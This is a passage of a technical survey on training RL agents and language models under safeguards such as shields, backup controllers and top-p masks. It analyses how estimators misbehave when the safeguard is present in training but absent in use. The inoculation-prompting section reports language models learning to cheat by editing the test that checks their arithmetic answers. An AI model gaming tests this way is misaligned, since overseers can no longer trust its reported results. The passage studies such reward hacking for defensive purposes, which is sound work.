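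Their appendix has better evidence that chance played a large part. Agents trained and tested without a controller should do equally well in all four controller experiments, since the controller never acted on them. But in 2D, the average success rate of the unpenalised ones ranged from 20% to 47%. Averages over ten runs can therefore differ by more than 25 points by chance, so when the simulated backup was off, the penalised agents' 12-point advantage over the unpenalised ones (46% against 34%) is weak evidence that the penalty helped. The fall from 92% to 34% is much more reliable because it compares the same agents in two conditions.

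Reliance on the backup controller grows only while the backup yields a higher return than the policy's current average, which suggests why seeds would differ. A run that happens to find a gentle approach early will seldom trigger the controller and so has little chance to become reliant on it, while one that starts out fast triggers it repeatedly and can come to depend on it.

### The comparison that comes closest to isolating the estimator

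Most of these comparisons change the reward or the data along with the update, but the comparison between logging the proposed command and logging the executed command changes only the recorded command and its probability. The controller, the reward and the learning algorithm stay the same. With PPO, logging the proposed command gave success rates of 85% to 96% in 2D with the controller on, compared with 0% to 2% for logging the executed command. On the pendulum, where the maximum return is 1,000, agents trained with the proposed command averaged 988 with or without the controller, while agents trained with the executed command averaged 851 with it and 307 without it.

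Hamilton and colleagues blame a lack of exploration near the safety boundary. The bias of naive scoring is another likely cause. Suppose the policy draws commands from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, and the controller executes a backup command b in place of the proposal. The update then moves the mean in proportion to

$$
A\,\frac{b-m}{\sigma^2}
$$

where A is the estimated advantage. If A is negative, the mean moves away from b. The controller goes on executing b, so the agent gets the same poor outcome again, and the growing distance makes the next push larger. Nothing in the data corrects the drift.

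The 2D results fit this account. With the precomputed fixed backup, the executed-command agents triggered the controller on nearly every step. Their average correction was 12.8, compared with 0.94 for agents that logged their proposals. Permitted commands run from −1 to 1, so the executed-command agents' proposals had ended up far outside that range.

SAC still worked on the pendulum when trained on executed commands, averaging about 985 with and without the controller. That agrees with Krasowski and colleagues' advice to log executed actions only for off-policy methods. Hamilton and colleagues found reliance less common with SAC than with PPO, but the docking results are weak evidence for this. SAC docked in at most 6% of 2D episodes under any configuration, so its success rate had little room to fall. Its returns did fall sharply in some cases. Without the simulated backup, the unpenalised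 SAC agents' average return in 2D fell from 0.5 to −49.

### Two shield experiments with opposite results

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested all four combinations of shielded and unshielded training and play in a two-player version of Snake. Their agents used Q-learning with a neural network, so the results bear on policy gradients only indirectly. At each crossing, the shield looks ahead and blocks corridors where the collision risk exceeds a threshold. Some agents trained with an "informed" shield, which also gives the agent a reward of −100 for each blocked action, even though the agent never takes that action.

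After 270,000 training steps, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one. The figures are for agents whose rewards encouraged them to cut off the other snake.

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Average reward without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 78 / 96 |
| Shield, 1% risk threshold | 698 | 906 | 39 / 93 |
| Informed shield, 1% threshold | 776 | 919 | 60 / 98 |
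| Informed shield, 50% threshold | 741 | 925 | 45 / 97 |

When tested without a shield, the agent that had trained without one did far better than the others. The shield had kept the other agents from the crashes that would have taught them which corridors to avoid. Langlois and Everitt's proof that Q-learning ignores a safeguard does not apply to a permanent shield like this one. With the strict threshold, penalising blocked actions recovered about half of the lost reward. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that it did not recover more because the penalty falls on moves that might lead to a crash several steps later, which makes the actual danger harder to identify.

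*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) reports a more favourable result with REINFORCE. It used six grid-world tasks in which the agent cannot see the full state, such as crossing a maze of traps without knowing its exact position. The shield masks any move that could lead to a forbidden state or a dead end. In two conditions, the agents trained with the shield for 1,000 of their 5,000 episodes. Carr and colleagues then either switched it off at once or faded it out. The counts below are averages over the six tasks, with at most one violation per episode.

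| Training | Violations during training | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield switched off abruptly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out | 27 | 5 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |

Shielding early in training roughly halved later violations, even when the shield was removed abruptly. It also led to higher rewards, because these tasks give a reward only at the end, which an unshielded agent rarely reaches early in training. In the maze, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield and reached the exit after about 47 with it. In another task, the unshielded agent learned to hide in a corner and received an average reward of −100, when the best possible was +991.

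Fading the shield out means applying it with a probability q that falls from 1 to 0. If the program draws afresh at each decision, the sampling policy is a mixture:

$$
\mu_q(a\mid s)=q\,\pi_{\text{guarded}}(a\mid s)+(1-q)\,\pi(a\mid s)
$$

Any q below 1 turns a hard safeguard into a soft one. At q = 0.99, the three-action example gives exactly the leaky filter, with C at 0.002. As q falls, the agent gradually takes more of the forbidden actions and learns their consequences, while the shield still prevents most of them. The updates stay on-policy throughout, provided the software scores each action under the distribution that produced it. The count of 27 is low partly because the shield was still often on, but the 5 violations afterwards suggest that the agents had learned something lasting.

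The most likely reason for the opposite results is that Carr and colleagues' agents kept learning after the shield was removed. The shield allows no violations, so all 1,867 in the abrupt condition must have occurred in the last 4,000 episodes, at a rate of nearly one every two episodes. The agents learned from these violations what to avoid. The snake agents played without the shield only in tests, when their training had stopped or paused.

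The tasks also differed in how much help an untrained agent needed. In Snake, an agent collects apples from the start, so the unshielded learner did well, while in the grid worlds the agent could reach the reward only with the shield. The two studies used different algorithms too, and neither varied these factors one at a time. Training the Snake agents for longer with the shield off would show how much the extra learning matters.

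Neither study isolates the effect of the estimator, because the shield changed which experiences the agents had. Importance weighting could not have corrected for the crashes missing from the snake agents' training data.

### Adding a shield after training

The right-hand side of the Snake table also shows what happened when a shield was added after training. With a shield on, the agent that had trained without one won 913 games and the agent that had trained with a similar one won 906, a gap small enough for chance alone to produce. Könighofer and colleagues found a much larger gap in an earlier experiment with a simpler agent. With the shield on, the agent that had trained with it won 96 of 100 games, and the one that had trained without it won 54. This simpler agent perceived only the distance to the next apple and could not tell dangerous apples from safe ones, so the crashes in unshielded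 training probably distorted its estimate of any apple's value.

Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, compared shields that act during both training and use (pre-shielding) with shields that act only in use (post-shielding). Other researchers, such as Pranger and Könighofer (2026) in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, use "pre-shield" for one that masks actions before the agent chooses and "post-shield" for one that replaces an unsafe choice. Brorholt and colleagues tested five simulated systems, including a bouncing ball, an oil pump and a car that follows another as closely as it safely can. They repeated each training and evaluation ten times, with 1,000 test runs per repetition. Their learning tool, UPPAAL Stratego, does not use policy gradients.

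Agents trained with the shield did better overall than agents that got it only after training. In the car-following task, where lower is better, the agents trained with the shield had an average cost of 6,912. The shield-later agents averaged 11,371 when the shield replaced each blocked action with a random safe one. Brorholt and colleagues also tried choosing the replacements more carefully, but the average was still 10,768 when they optimised the choice for cost and 11,493 when they followed the agent's own preferences. The higher cost therefore came mainly from the policy, which had learned a way of driving that the shield interrupted about 13 times per run. In the bouncing-ball task, the agent trained with the shield also learned a simpler strategy and learned it faster, because it spent no time in unsafe situations.

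Hamilton and colleagues' results suggest that adding a safeguard after training does little harm if the agent has already learned to behave safely. In the 2D docking task, PPO agents that had learned to obey the speed limit docked 93% of the time alone and 91% with the simulated backup controller, which intervened less than once per episode. Agents trained without a penalty for speeding improved from 27% to 73% when the same controller was added, though agents that had trained with it reached 92%.

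Adding a controller after training can also greatly reduce success. In 3D, the simulated smallest-change controller cut the success rate of penalised agents from 80% to 3%. But agents trained with this controller also succeeded only 3% of the time, and it intervened on every step. The controller itself caused the failure, so correcting for the mismatch between training and use would not have helped.

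None of these experiments tested importance weighting. It fits most naturally when a safeguard is added after training, because a policy trained without a mask normally tries every action the mask would allow. The agents trained without a safeguard learned from unweighted data, so their losses show the effect of leaving the mismatch uncorrected, but not how much a correction would recover.

### Inoculation prompting

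Language-model developers sometimes deliberately use different prompts in training and deployment. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the training prompts that permits or requests behaviour they want to avoid, such as cheating on a test, then remove the instruction before deployment. Unlike a protective prompt, this instruction makes the behaviour more common in the training data. The developers hope the model will learn to cheat only when a prompt allows it.

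In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task that makes cheating easy to count. The model can edit two files, one with an arithmetic puzzle and one with the test that checks its answer. It earns the training reward if the test passes. A separate check, hidden from the model, determines whether the answer really solves the puzzle. Training used GRPO, a relative of PPO. *Countdown-Code* includes inoculation prompting among the remedies it explores.

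Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, and two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the others on solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which cheated, before applying the same reinforcement learning. After this training, one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated on 96% of puzzles when it always chose its most likely token and on 85% when it sampled at the standard temperature of 1. The weights and prompt were the same, so the 11-point difference came from the decoding settings.

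What an inoculation prompt does to the deployed model depends on how training in one context carries over to another. Write x for the puzzle, i for the added instruction and y for an answer. One small training step of size α on answers to the instructed prompt changes the probability of an answer y′ to the plain prompt by roughly

$$
\Delta\log\pi(y'\mid x)\approx \alpha\,\nabla\log\pi(y'\mid x)\cdot\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,i)}\big[A(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x,i)\big]
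$$

A neural network uses the same weights for both prompts, so training with the instruction teaches the deployed model some of the cheating and some of the arithmetic. If the model stored separate parameters for each prompt, the product would be zero and the deployed model would learn neither. Inoculation succeeds to the extent that the arithmetic transfers without the cheating.

Inoculation doesn't use an importance ratio, and adding one would defeat its purpose. Weighting each answer by π(y|x)/π(y|x,i) would give the gradient of the model's training reward under the plain prompt. The faulty test rewards cheating whether or not the prompt permits it, so the corrected update would reinforce cheating in the deployed model whenever cheating scored higher than the average answer. Developers use inoculation because they suspect that the reward doesn't measure what they want, and importance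 weighting relies on the reward being right.

The method also relies on generalisation, so it will probably give only partial protection. Khalifa and colleagues found that cheating learned in their puzzles spread to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems with quite different prompts. Since cheating can spread between such different prompts, leaving one instruction out of the prompt is unlikely to prevent all of it.

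## Actions the safeguard never lets through

Crashes are missing from the snake agents' data, and the same kind of gap arises whenever a hard safeguard is on during sampling and off at deployment. The gap is easy to overlook because the importance ratios on the collected samples look harmless.

### The support condition

Importance weighting requires the sampling policy's support to cover the target's, a condition that Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, call full support:

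$$
\mu(a\mid s)>0\quad\text{whenever}\quad\pi_{\text{target}}(a\mid s)>0
$$

The condition requires that the sampling policy can take every action the target policy can take, but not the reverse. It fails in the guard-removed case because the target is the bare policy, which picks C with probability 0.2, while the mask gives C a sampling probability of zero. It holds in the guard-added case, where the bare policy sometimes samples C but the target never picks it, so those samples get a weight of zero.

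Support depends on which actions reached the environment. Suppose a fallback executes B whenever the policy proposes C, and the log records the proposals. The reward logged beside C is then B's reward, so the data contain no evidence about what C does. Support looks complete anyway, because the bare policy made the proposals and every importance ratio is therefore exactly one.

### The missing term

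If A now earns 1, B earns 0 and C earns −5, the bare policy's expected return is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the true gradient on the three logits is (0.75, 0.15, −0.90). A step along this gradient lowers C's logit sharply and raises B's slightly, because B earns more than the average.

With the mask on, the data contain A and B in the proportions 0.625 and 0.375. The importance ratio is 0.8 for both, which is the pass rate Z. Multiplying each sampling probability by its ratio gives back the bare policy's probability, so the weighted estimate without a baseline averages

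$$
\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[\rho\,r\,\nabla\log\pi\big]=\sum_{a\ \text{allowed}} r(a)\,\nabla\pi(a)=\nabla J_{\text{bare}}-\sum_{c\ \text{blocked}} r(c)\,\nabla\pi(c)
$$

The last sum is the contribution of the blocked actions, which is (0.50, 0.30, −0.80) in the example. Without it, the estimate is (0.25, −0.15, −0.10). C's component is one-ninth of its correct size, and B's has the wrong sign because B looks worse than average when C's losses are left out. The estimate depends only on which actions are blocked, so it would be the same if the safeguard replaced C with a fallback action, as long as the ratio used the probabilities of the executed actions.

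No reweighting of the masked data can recover the missing term. If C earned +5 instead of −5, the true gradient would be (−0.25, −0.45, +0.70), but the masked data would be the same. An estimator that uses only those data gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one of them. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a target as only partly identified, meaning that even unlimited data would only narrow it down to a range. In longer tasks, a single blocked step removes every trajectory that passes through it.

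Weighting the masked data also gives the wrong return for the bare policy, 0.5 instead of −0.5. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that this error always equals the negative of the expected reward on the unsupported actions. In their example, rewards lie between −1 and 0, a good policy earns −0.1 and a bad one earns −0.7. If the bad policy spends at least 60% of its probability on unsupported actions, the learner may choose it even with infinite data, because the estimator in effect scores those actions as 0, the highest possible reward in the example.

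### A check on the average ratio

The average importance ratio shows how much support is missing. It is 1 with full support, but under a mask it equals the pass rate. Here every ratio is 0.8, so the average falls short of 1 by 0.2, which is the probability that the bare policy gives to blocked actions. Sachdeva and colleagues prove this relation and use it to measure missing support without a list of the blocked actions. Engineers often check for very large ratios instead, but that check would not detect the problem here.

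The check works only if the log records the probabilities that the safeguard produced. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, note that vLLM, a popular text-generation engine, by default returns log-probabilities computed before it drops unlikely tokens. The ratio computed from these values is one even though the two policies differ.

The average ratio can also be misleading in a small batch. Under the leaky filter, about 82% of batches of 100 contain no C, and the average ratio in those batches is about 0.80 as well. The filter's weighted estimate is still unbiased, because each rare sample of C gets a weight of 100.

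### The baseline becomes a guess about the blocked actions

With full support, a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged even off-policy, provided the importance ratio also multiplies the baseline term. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give the proof, which depends on the weighted scores averaging to zero. Under a mask they average to ∇Z instead. Because all the probabilities add up to one, whatever the allowed actions gain the blocked ones lose, and the estimate with baseline b becomes

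$$
\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[\rho\,(r-b)\,\nabla\log\pi\big]=\sum_{a\ \text{allowed}} r(a)\,\nabla\pi(a)+b\sum_{c\ \text{blocked}}\nabla\pi(c)
$$

This is the gradient the bare policy would have if every blocked action received a reward of b. Choosing a baseline therefore means guessing the reward of actions nobody has observed, and using no baseline is the same as guessing zero.

| Estimate | Reward assumed for C | A | B | C |
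|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | −5 | +0.75 | +0.15 | −0.90 |
| Weighted, no baseline | 0 | +0.25 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Weighted, baseline 0.625 | 0.625 | +0.1875 | −0.1875 | 0 |
| Weighted, baseline 1 | 1 | +0.15 | −0.21 | +0.06 |

Most training runs would produce the third row, because 0.625 is the average reward in the masked data, which learned value functions and group averages both estimate. This update doesn't change the logit of C, the dangerous action. C still becomes slightly less likely because A's logit rises, but at first its probability falls about 30 times more slowly than under the true gradient. If the logits follow this update in very small steps, C still has a probability of about 0.05 when the guarded return reaches 0.99, and the bare policy's return is only about 0.70.

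That row also equals the pass rate times the gradient of the guarded return. A developer who adds importance weights to train the bare policy but keeps the usual baseline therefore trains the guarded policy instead.

In the last row, C becomes more likely, even though the safeguard exists to prevent it. The update to its logit is π(C)·Z·(b − V_guard), which is positive whenever the baseline b is above the guarded average V_guard. This can happen even in correct code. GRPO subtracts one average for all the answers to a prompt, and that average is too high once an answer has gone wrong. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) shows that such an update pulls the policy towards the sampler after promising beginnings and pushes it away after flawed ones. If the sampler has a mask, pushing the policy away from it makes the blocked actions more likely.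 A safeguard that intervenes mostly when things are going badly would block actions in the same states where this happens.

### When the safeguard arrives after training

In the guard-added case, the ratio is 1/Z on allowed actions and 0 on blocked ones. The score must be the guarded policy's, as for any gradient of J_guard. The weighted average is then

$$
\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi_{\text{guarded}}(a)}{\pi(a)}\,(r-b)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{guarded}}(a)\Big]=\nabla J_{\text{guard}}
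$$

for any b that does not depend on the action. In the example, samples of A and B get a weight of 1.25 and samples of C get none, which gives the exact gradient (0.234, −0.234, 0). C's reward of −5 has no influence, as it should not if C can never happen in use.

The estimator wastes data. In a single state, n samples from the bare policy give about as much information as Z·n samples from the guarded one, so the example loses a fifth of its data. On the largest µRTS map, where an untrained policy's pass rate was about 0.003, the estimator would discard about 997 of every 1,000 samples and multiply the rest by about 330. Sampling with the mask on would require far fewer samples there.

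Z is easy to compute when the program can list the actions, but hard when a classifier judges whole answers. For a single decision, the developer can avoid computing Z by discarding the blocked samples, averaging the rest with the bare score, and using the guarded average as the baseline. The expected gradient is unchanged, for the same reason that naive masking is correct with an exact baseline.

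If the safeguard substitutes an action, support requires that the bare policy sometimes try the substitute too. Replacing C with B meets this condition, and B's weight becomes 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. With continuous commands, adding a safeguard after training can break support, just as removing one can. A backup controller may issue one exact steering angle, and projection puts positive probability on the boundary of the safe set. A policy that draws its commands from a normal distribution has zero probability of landing exactly on that angle or boundary. The simplest solution is to run the safeguard during training.

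### Top-p sampling as a mask on tokens

Language-model developers ran into the missing-action problem with top-p and top-k sampling, which are ordinary text-generation settings. Both keep only some tokens (top-k keeps the k most likely) and give the rest a probability of exactly zero. If the trainer then computes probabilities over the full vocabulary, it is doing naive masking.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect by training a two-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-2B, on mathematics problems with top-k 20 followed by top-p 0.95. Counting answers that ran past the length limit as failures made the average advantage per token negative (−0.08) and raised the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. Leaving those answers out of the update made the average advantage positive (+0.30) and lowered the entropy. When sampling excluded no tokens, the two choices had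 almost the same effect. The direction agrees with the last row of the table, because a negative average advantage acts like a baseline that is too high and moves probability towards tokens that are never sampled.

Importance ratios left 98% of the difference between the two treatments in place, because the exact ratio under truncation is the pass rate, which averaged 0.99. Wang and colleagues also prove that no other non-zero weighting of the sampled tokens removes the drift that a constant advantage causes in the logits.

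A mask that removes only about 1% of the probability can make training collapse. When over-length answers counted as failures, accuracy on held-out problems fell from 45.8% to 28.1% after 25 steps and to zero after 50. Each update moved probability to unsampled tokens, which widened the gap between the masked and unmasked policies and made the next shift larger. The comparison probably understates what a fixed safeguard could do in a single state. Top-k and top-p recompute their list from the current policy, so a token that becomes likely enough will eventually appear in the data and earn its own reward, whereas a permanently blocked action never will. But the comparison may overstate the effect over a whole answer, because a long answer contains thousands of masked decisions and most safeguards would act less often.

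### Reusing the sampling mask

DeepSeek (2025) describes a fix called Keep Sampling Mask in its technical report on the model DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek wanted to use top-p sampling in training because it prevents extremely unlikely tokens from becoming targets for the update. But the old policy that sampled the text and the new policy under training then had different sets of possible actions, which violated the assumptions of importance sampling and destabilised training. DeepSeek therefore saved the list of permitted tokens at each position and applied it again when computing the new policy's probabilities. DeepSeek gives no separate measurement of the fix but reports that top-p with the saved mask kept the model's language consistent during training.

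As *Stale but Stable* (2026) spells out, the trainer applies the saved list as an ordinary mask on the logits, so the importance ratio compares two distributions with the same support:

$$
\rho=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\,/\,Z_{\text{new}}(s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,/\,Z_{\text{old}}(s)}
$$

Both pass rates use the saved list. If the policy has not changed since sampling, the ratio is one and the result is the correct gradient for a masked policy, which is (0.234, −0.234, 0) in the three-action example. The baseline is again harmless. *Stale but Stable* took the simpler route of switching truncation off during sampling. That is reasonable for top-p, but switching off a safeguard that has to prevent harm during training would defeat its purpose.

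Wang and colleagues tested the same kind of correction by rebuilding the list of permitted tokens in the trainer. In the two-billion-parameter runs, it shrank the difference between the two treatments of over-length answers to about 4% of its original size, and accuracy reached 69.2% after 100 steps. They also trained a nine-billion-parameter model for ten more steps from a checkpoint that scored 78.7%. Accuracy fell to 75.3% without the correction and rose to 84.2% with it.

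All the nine-billion-parameter tests kept truncation on, so they measured the masked system, and for that system the correction is right. Top-p usually stays on when people use a language model, so DeepSeek's method improves roughly the distribution that users will meet. (A saved list does ignore one effect, namely that changing the weights can change which tokens make the list. A safeguard with a fixed list of forbidden actions has no such effect.)

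If the mask is removed after training, the method has maximised J_guard, but the deployed policy's return is J_bare. With top-p, this usually means a small amount of probability on odd tokens, whereas with a filter that blocked dangerous commands, it means a tendency to issue them that training never corrected. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes an exact guarantee for the intended objective from an unbiased estimator for a modified one. Replaying a mask that will be absent at deployment gives only an unbiased estimator for the modified objective.

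### Learning when support is missing

The data contain no rewards for blocked actions, so when the safeguard is on during training and off during use, every remedy relies on an assumption from outside the data. Sachdeva and colleagues compared three approaches in problems with a single decision: restricting the actions, extrapolating the rewards and restricting the policies. They turned an image-classification dataset and a credit-card fraud dataset into decision problems and set the sampling probability of unlikely actions to zero.

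Restricting the actions means forbidding the deployed policy from taking any action the sampling policy could not take. This in effect keeps the safeguard on and removes the support problem. It assumes that the safeguard's rule is available during deployment and that it allows good actions. In the experiments, this restriction performed poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best action. That is less of a worry with a safeguard that blocks only harmful actions.

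If the original rule takes too much computation to run in use, a learned copy may work instead. Zabounidis and colleagues also trained some masked agents to predict which actions were valid. In Craftax, a survival game, such an agent scored 43.2 when its predictions replaced the real mask. An agent trained with the mask but not to predict valid actions scored −0.9 when the mask was removed, and one trained without a mask scored 43.9. This approach depends on the predictor staying accurate in the states the agent meets later.

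Extrapolating the rewards means filling in an estimate r̂(c) for each blocked action and adding its contribution to the gradient:

$$
\sum_{c\ \text{blocked}}\hat r(c)\,\nabla\pi(c)
$$

The error in the estimated return is then the error in r̂, weighted by how often the policy picks the blocked actions. One option is to set r̂ to the worst possible reward, which requires knowing how low the reward can go. Another is to fit a model to the observed rewards, which assumes that its predictions are accurate for actions missing from the data. As Sachdeva and colleagues gave their reward model fewer input features, the methods that relied on it performed substantially worse.

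A safeguard makes a blocked action's reward easier to estimate, because the developer already believes that the action is bad. The gradient on C's logit has the right sign for any assumed reward below 0.625, the average reward of the allowed actions. Assuming a reward of −1 gives a gradient of (0.35, −0.09, −0.26), which discourages C, but too weakly. If the log records proposals, the developer can attach the assumed reward to each blocked one and needs no importance ratio. The penalties for interventions in the docking and Snake experiments work this way. In longer tasks, the assumed reward has to account for everything that would have followed the blocked action, which is harder to judge. Methods that learn a value function have the same problem when they estimate the value of an action that never appears in their data.

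The third approach uses the average ratio to measure how much probability a learned policy places on unsupported actions, and limits that amount. It assumes accurate logged probabilities and enough data to estimate the average. With a limit of 1% and a worst reward of −5, the blocked actions can lower the expected return by at most 0.05. But the limit is an average over situations, so a policy could meet it and still always choose a blocked action in 1% of situations.

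Sachdeva and colleagues show that enforcing this limit amounts to shifting all rewards by a constant, so a deliberately chosen baseline can enforce it. They recommend using the baseline because it needs no reward model and did well on both datasets. On the images, its accuracy fell only from 88.4% to 84.7% as the share of unsupported actions rose from 43% to 81%. The performance of plain importance weighting depended heavily on where zero lay in the range of rewards. It did much worse when they moved the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0, because the unsupported actions then counted as the best available.

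A developer can also calculate bounds on the return without estimating the unknown reward. In the example, the bare return is 0.5 + 0.2·r(C). If all rewards lie between −5 and 1, the bare return lies between −0.5 and 0.7, and maximising the lower bound is the same as assuming the worst reward. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) narrows such ranges by adding assumptions, for instance that similar situations have similar average rewards. This assumption may be reasonable for recommending films, but it is risky for a safeguard, which is often placed where a small change in the action turns a good outcome into a disaster.

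## Importance weights over a whole trajectory

Importance weighting can in principle recover the deployed policy's gradient if support is complete, as it is when a developer removes a soft safeguard or adds a mask after training. For one decision, the correction is a single ratio. But a car journey or a language model's answer contains hundreds or thousands of decisions, and each one affects which situations come next, so an exact correction must also include the earlier decisions.

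### The exact gradient for many steps

The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. As Tong, Li and Sheng (2026), in *Importance Sampling Done Right with Off-Policy Data in Fully-Utilized LLM RL Systems*, write out, the environment's factors cancel when the target's trajectory probability is divided by the sampler's. This leaves the full-trajectory weight:

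$$
W(\tau)=\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_\mu(\tau)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t,\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}
$$

Multiplying the REINFORCE estimate by this weight gives the exact gradient from the sampler's data:

$$
\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\Big[W(\tau)\,R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]
$$

Here π is the target policy, including the safeguard if the deployed system has one. The estimate is unbiased if the sampler can produce every trajectory the target can.

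The environment's factors cancel only if the environment behaves the same way in training and in use, so the safeguard's effect has to count as part of μ, not the environment.

### Dropping the later ratios

The score of the action at step t doesn't always need the whole weight. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, split W into the ratios up to step t and the ratios after it. Averaged over the sampler's later choices, the later ratios times the return equal Q(s_t,a_t) for the target policy, which is the average return if the target acts from then on. Subtracting the target's value function as a baseline turns Q into the advantage A, and the gradient becomes

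$$
\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\Big[\rho_{1:t}\,A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],\qquad \rho_{1:t}=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\rho_i
$$

The product ρ₁:ₜ is the prefix weight, also called the per-decision weight. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that its variance is strictly lower than the full weight's whenever the two policies differ in some later state that the sampler can reach. If the policies differ only slightly and by the same amount at every step, the full weight's variance is about T/t times the prefix weight's, so the reduction is largest for early tokens.

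The formula requires the target policy's advantage, which developers rarely have. Most language-model training gives one reward at the end of an answer, so the reward estimates what an action is worth when the sampler writes the rest of the answer. Only the ratios for later actions can correct this. Zhang et al. and Cai et al. both train with rewards compared across a group of the sampler's answers, so their proofs of unbiasedness don't cover the algorithms they run. *Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen et al., 2026) acknowledges the same problem in one of its own objectives, where weighting corrects how often each answer counts but leaves the advantage biased.

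A safeguard can make this error large. If a supervisor usually corrects the steering two seconds after a swerve towards a cliff, the swerve looks harmless in the data, and the prefix weight at the moment of the swerve does not account for the later correction.

### What the single-token ratio leaves out

PPO and GRPO in their usual forms keep only ρ_t, the ratio for the current action or token. They drop ρ₁:ₜ₋₁, the product of the earlier ratios, which measures how much more often the target policy reaches this point than the sampling policy does. *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (Siboni, 2026) shows that in a language model, where exactly one sequence of tokens leads to each state, this product equals the ratio of the two policies' probabilities of reaching that state. A robot arm can reach the same position by many routes, so the product equals that ratio only on average, which adds noise.

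Suppose C, the dangerous action in the three-action example, leads to a second state where the policy chooses between braking and driving on, and the leaky filter does not alter this choice. The token ratio for braking is one. But the bare policy reaches this state in 20% of runs and the sampler reaches it in 0.2%, so the correct prefix weight is 100. Training with only the token ratio therefore gives updates from this state one-hundredth of their proper weight. A policy with separate parameters for each state would still learn to brake but would take longer. But a neural network shares parameters between states, so updates from the common states can overwhelm the few from this one.

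Adding a safeguard after training causes the opposite error. Suppose a mask will block 1% of the bare policy's probability at every token. In a 1,000-token answer, the bare policy samples its first blocked token after about 100 tokens on average, so about 90% of the answer follows a token that the deployed system cannot produce. The prefix weight is zero from that token onwards, but the token ratio is zero only at blocked tokens, so training with the token ratio continues on text that cannot occur in use.

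Omitting the earlier ratios makes little difference when their product stays close to one. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* describes the token-level objective as a first-order approximation to the expected reward of whole answers, and says the approximation is likely to hold only when both staleness and engine mismatch are small. Even small gaps compound over a long answer. If every ratio in a 1,000-token prefix were 1.001, the product would be about 2.7.

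According to Siboni, the dropped factor systematically changes the gradient when two conditions hold. Later actions must still be able to affect the reward, and their value must depend on what came before. If the policy can do equally well after every prefix, the errors largely cancel. Safeguards tend to meet both conditions because they usually block early choices that would change what the policy should do next.

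To measure the error exactly, Siboni enumerated every six-token sequence from a vocabulary of four tokens. The reward depended only on the last token. At the largest gap tested, an average KL divergence of about 0.33, the token-ratio gradient had a cosine of 0.20 with the true gradient, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This error is a bias, so collecting more data would not reduce it.

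### Second moments and effective sample size

The exact weight removes the bias but can add a great deal of variance. With full support its average is one, so its variance is its second moment minus one. For a single decision, the second moment is

$$
\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[\rho^2\big]=\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2}{\mu(a)}
$$

The effective sample size is the number of samples divided by the second moment of the weights. It estimates how many on-policy samples would be about as informative. The true number also depends on how the weights are related to the rewards, but Tong and colleagues cite a general bound on the variance of the weighted estimate. The variance is at most the square of the largest possible value of the unweighted quantity, divided by the effective sample size.

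If the leaky filter is on in training and off in use, the second moment of the weights is 0.25/0.62375 + 0.09/0.37425 + 0.04/0.002, or about 20.6, of which C contributes 20. So 100 samples are worth about five drawn from the deployed policy.

Second moments multiply when the same gap occurs independently at each step. The table applies this to the full-trajectory weight in several cases.

| Change between training and use | Second moment | Worth of 10,000 samples |
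|---|---|---|
| Leaky filter removed, one decision | 20.6 | 484 |
| Leaky filter removed, two decisions | 426 | 23 |
| Leaky filter removed, three decisions | 8,800 | 1.1 |
| Mask added, blocking 1% at each of 1,000 tokens | 23,000 | 0.4 |
| Mask added, blocking 1% at each of the first 10 tokens | 1.11 | 9,040 |
| Filter added on the finished answer, passing 99% | 1.01 | 9,900 |

When the deployed policy adds a mask that blocks 1% of the probability at each token, the ratio is 1/0.99 for allowed tokens and zero for blocked ones, so its second moment is 1/0.99 per token. Over 1,000 tokens, that compounds to about 23,000. Only about one in 23,000 answers sampled without the mask avoids every blocked token, and that answer receives a weight of about 23,000. A filter that rejects 1% of finished answers makes only one decision per answer, so the second moment for the whole answer is 1/0.99.

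Moving the same rule to the end of the answer would not help, because a final filter that rejected every answer containing a blocked token would also pass only one in 23,000. The important quantity is how much of the policy's probability the safeguard removes over the whole trajectory, which depends on both where it acts and how often it blocks.

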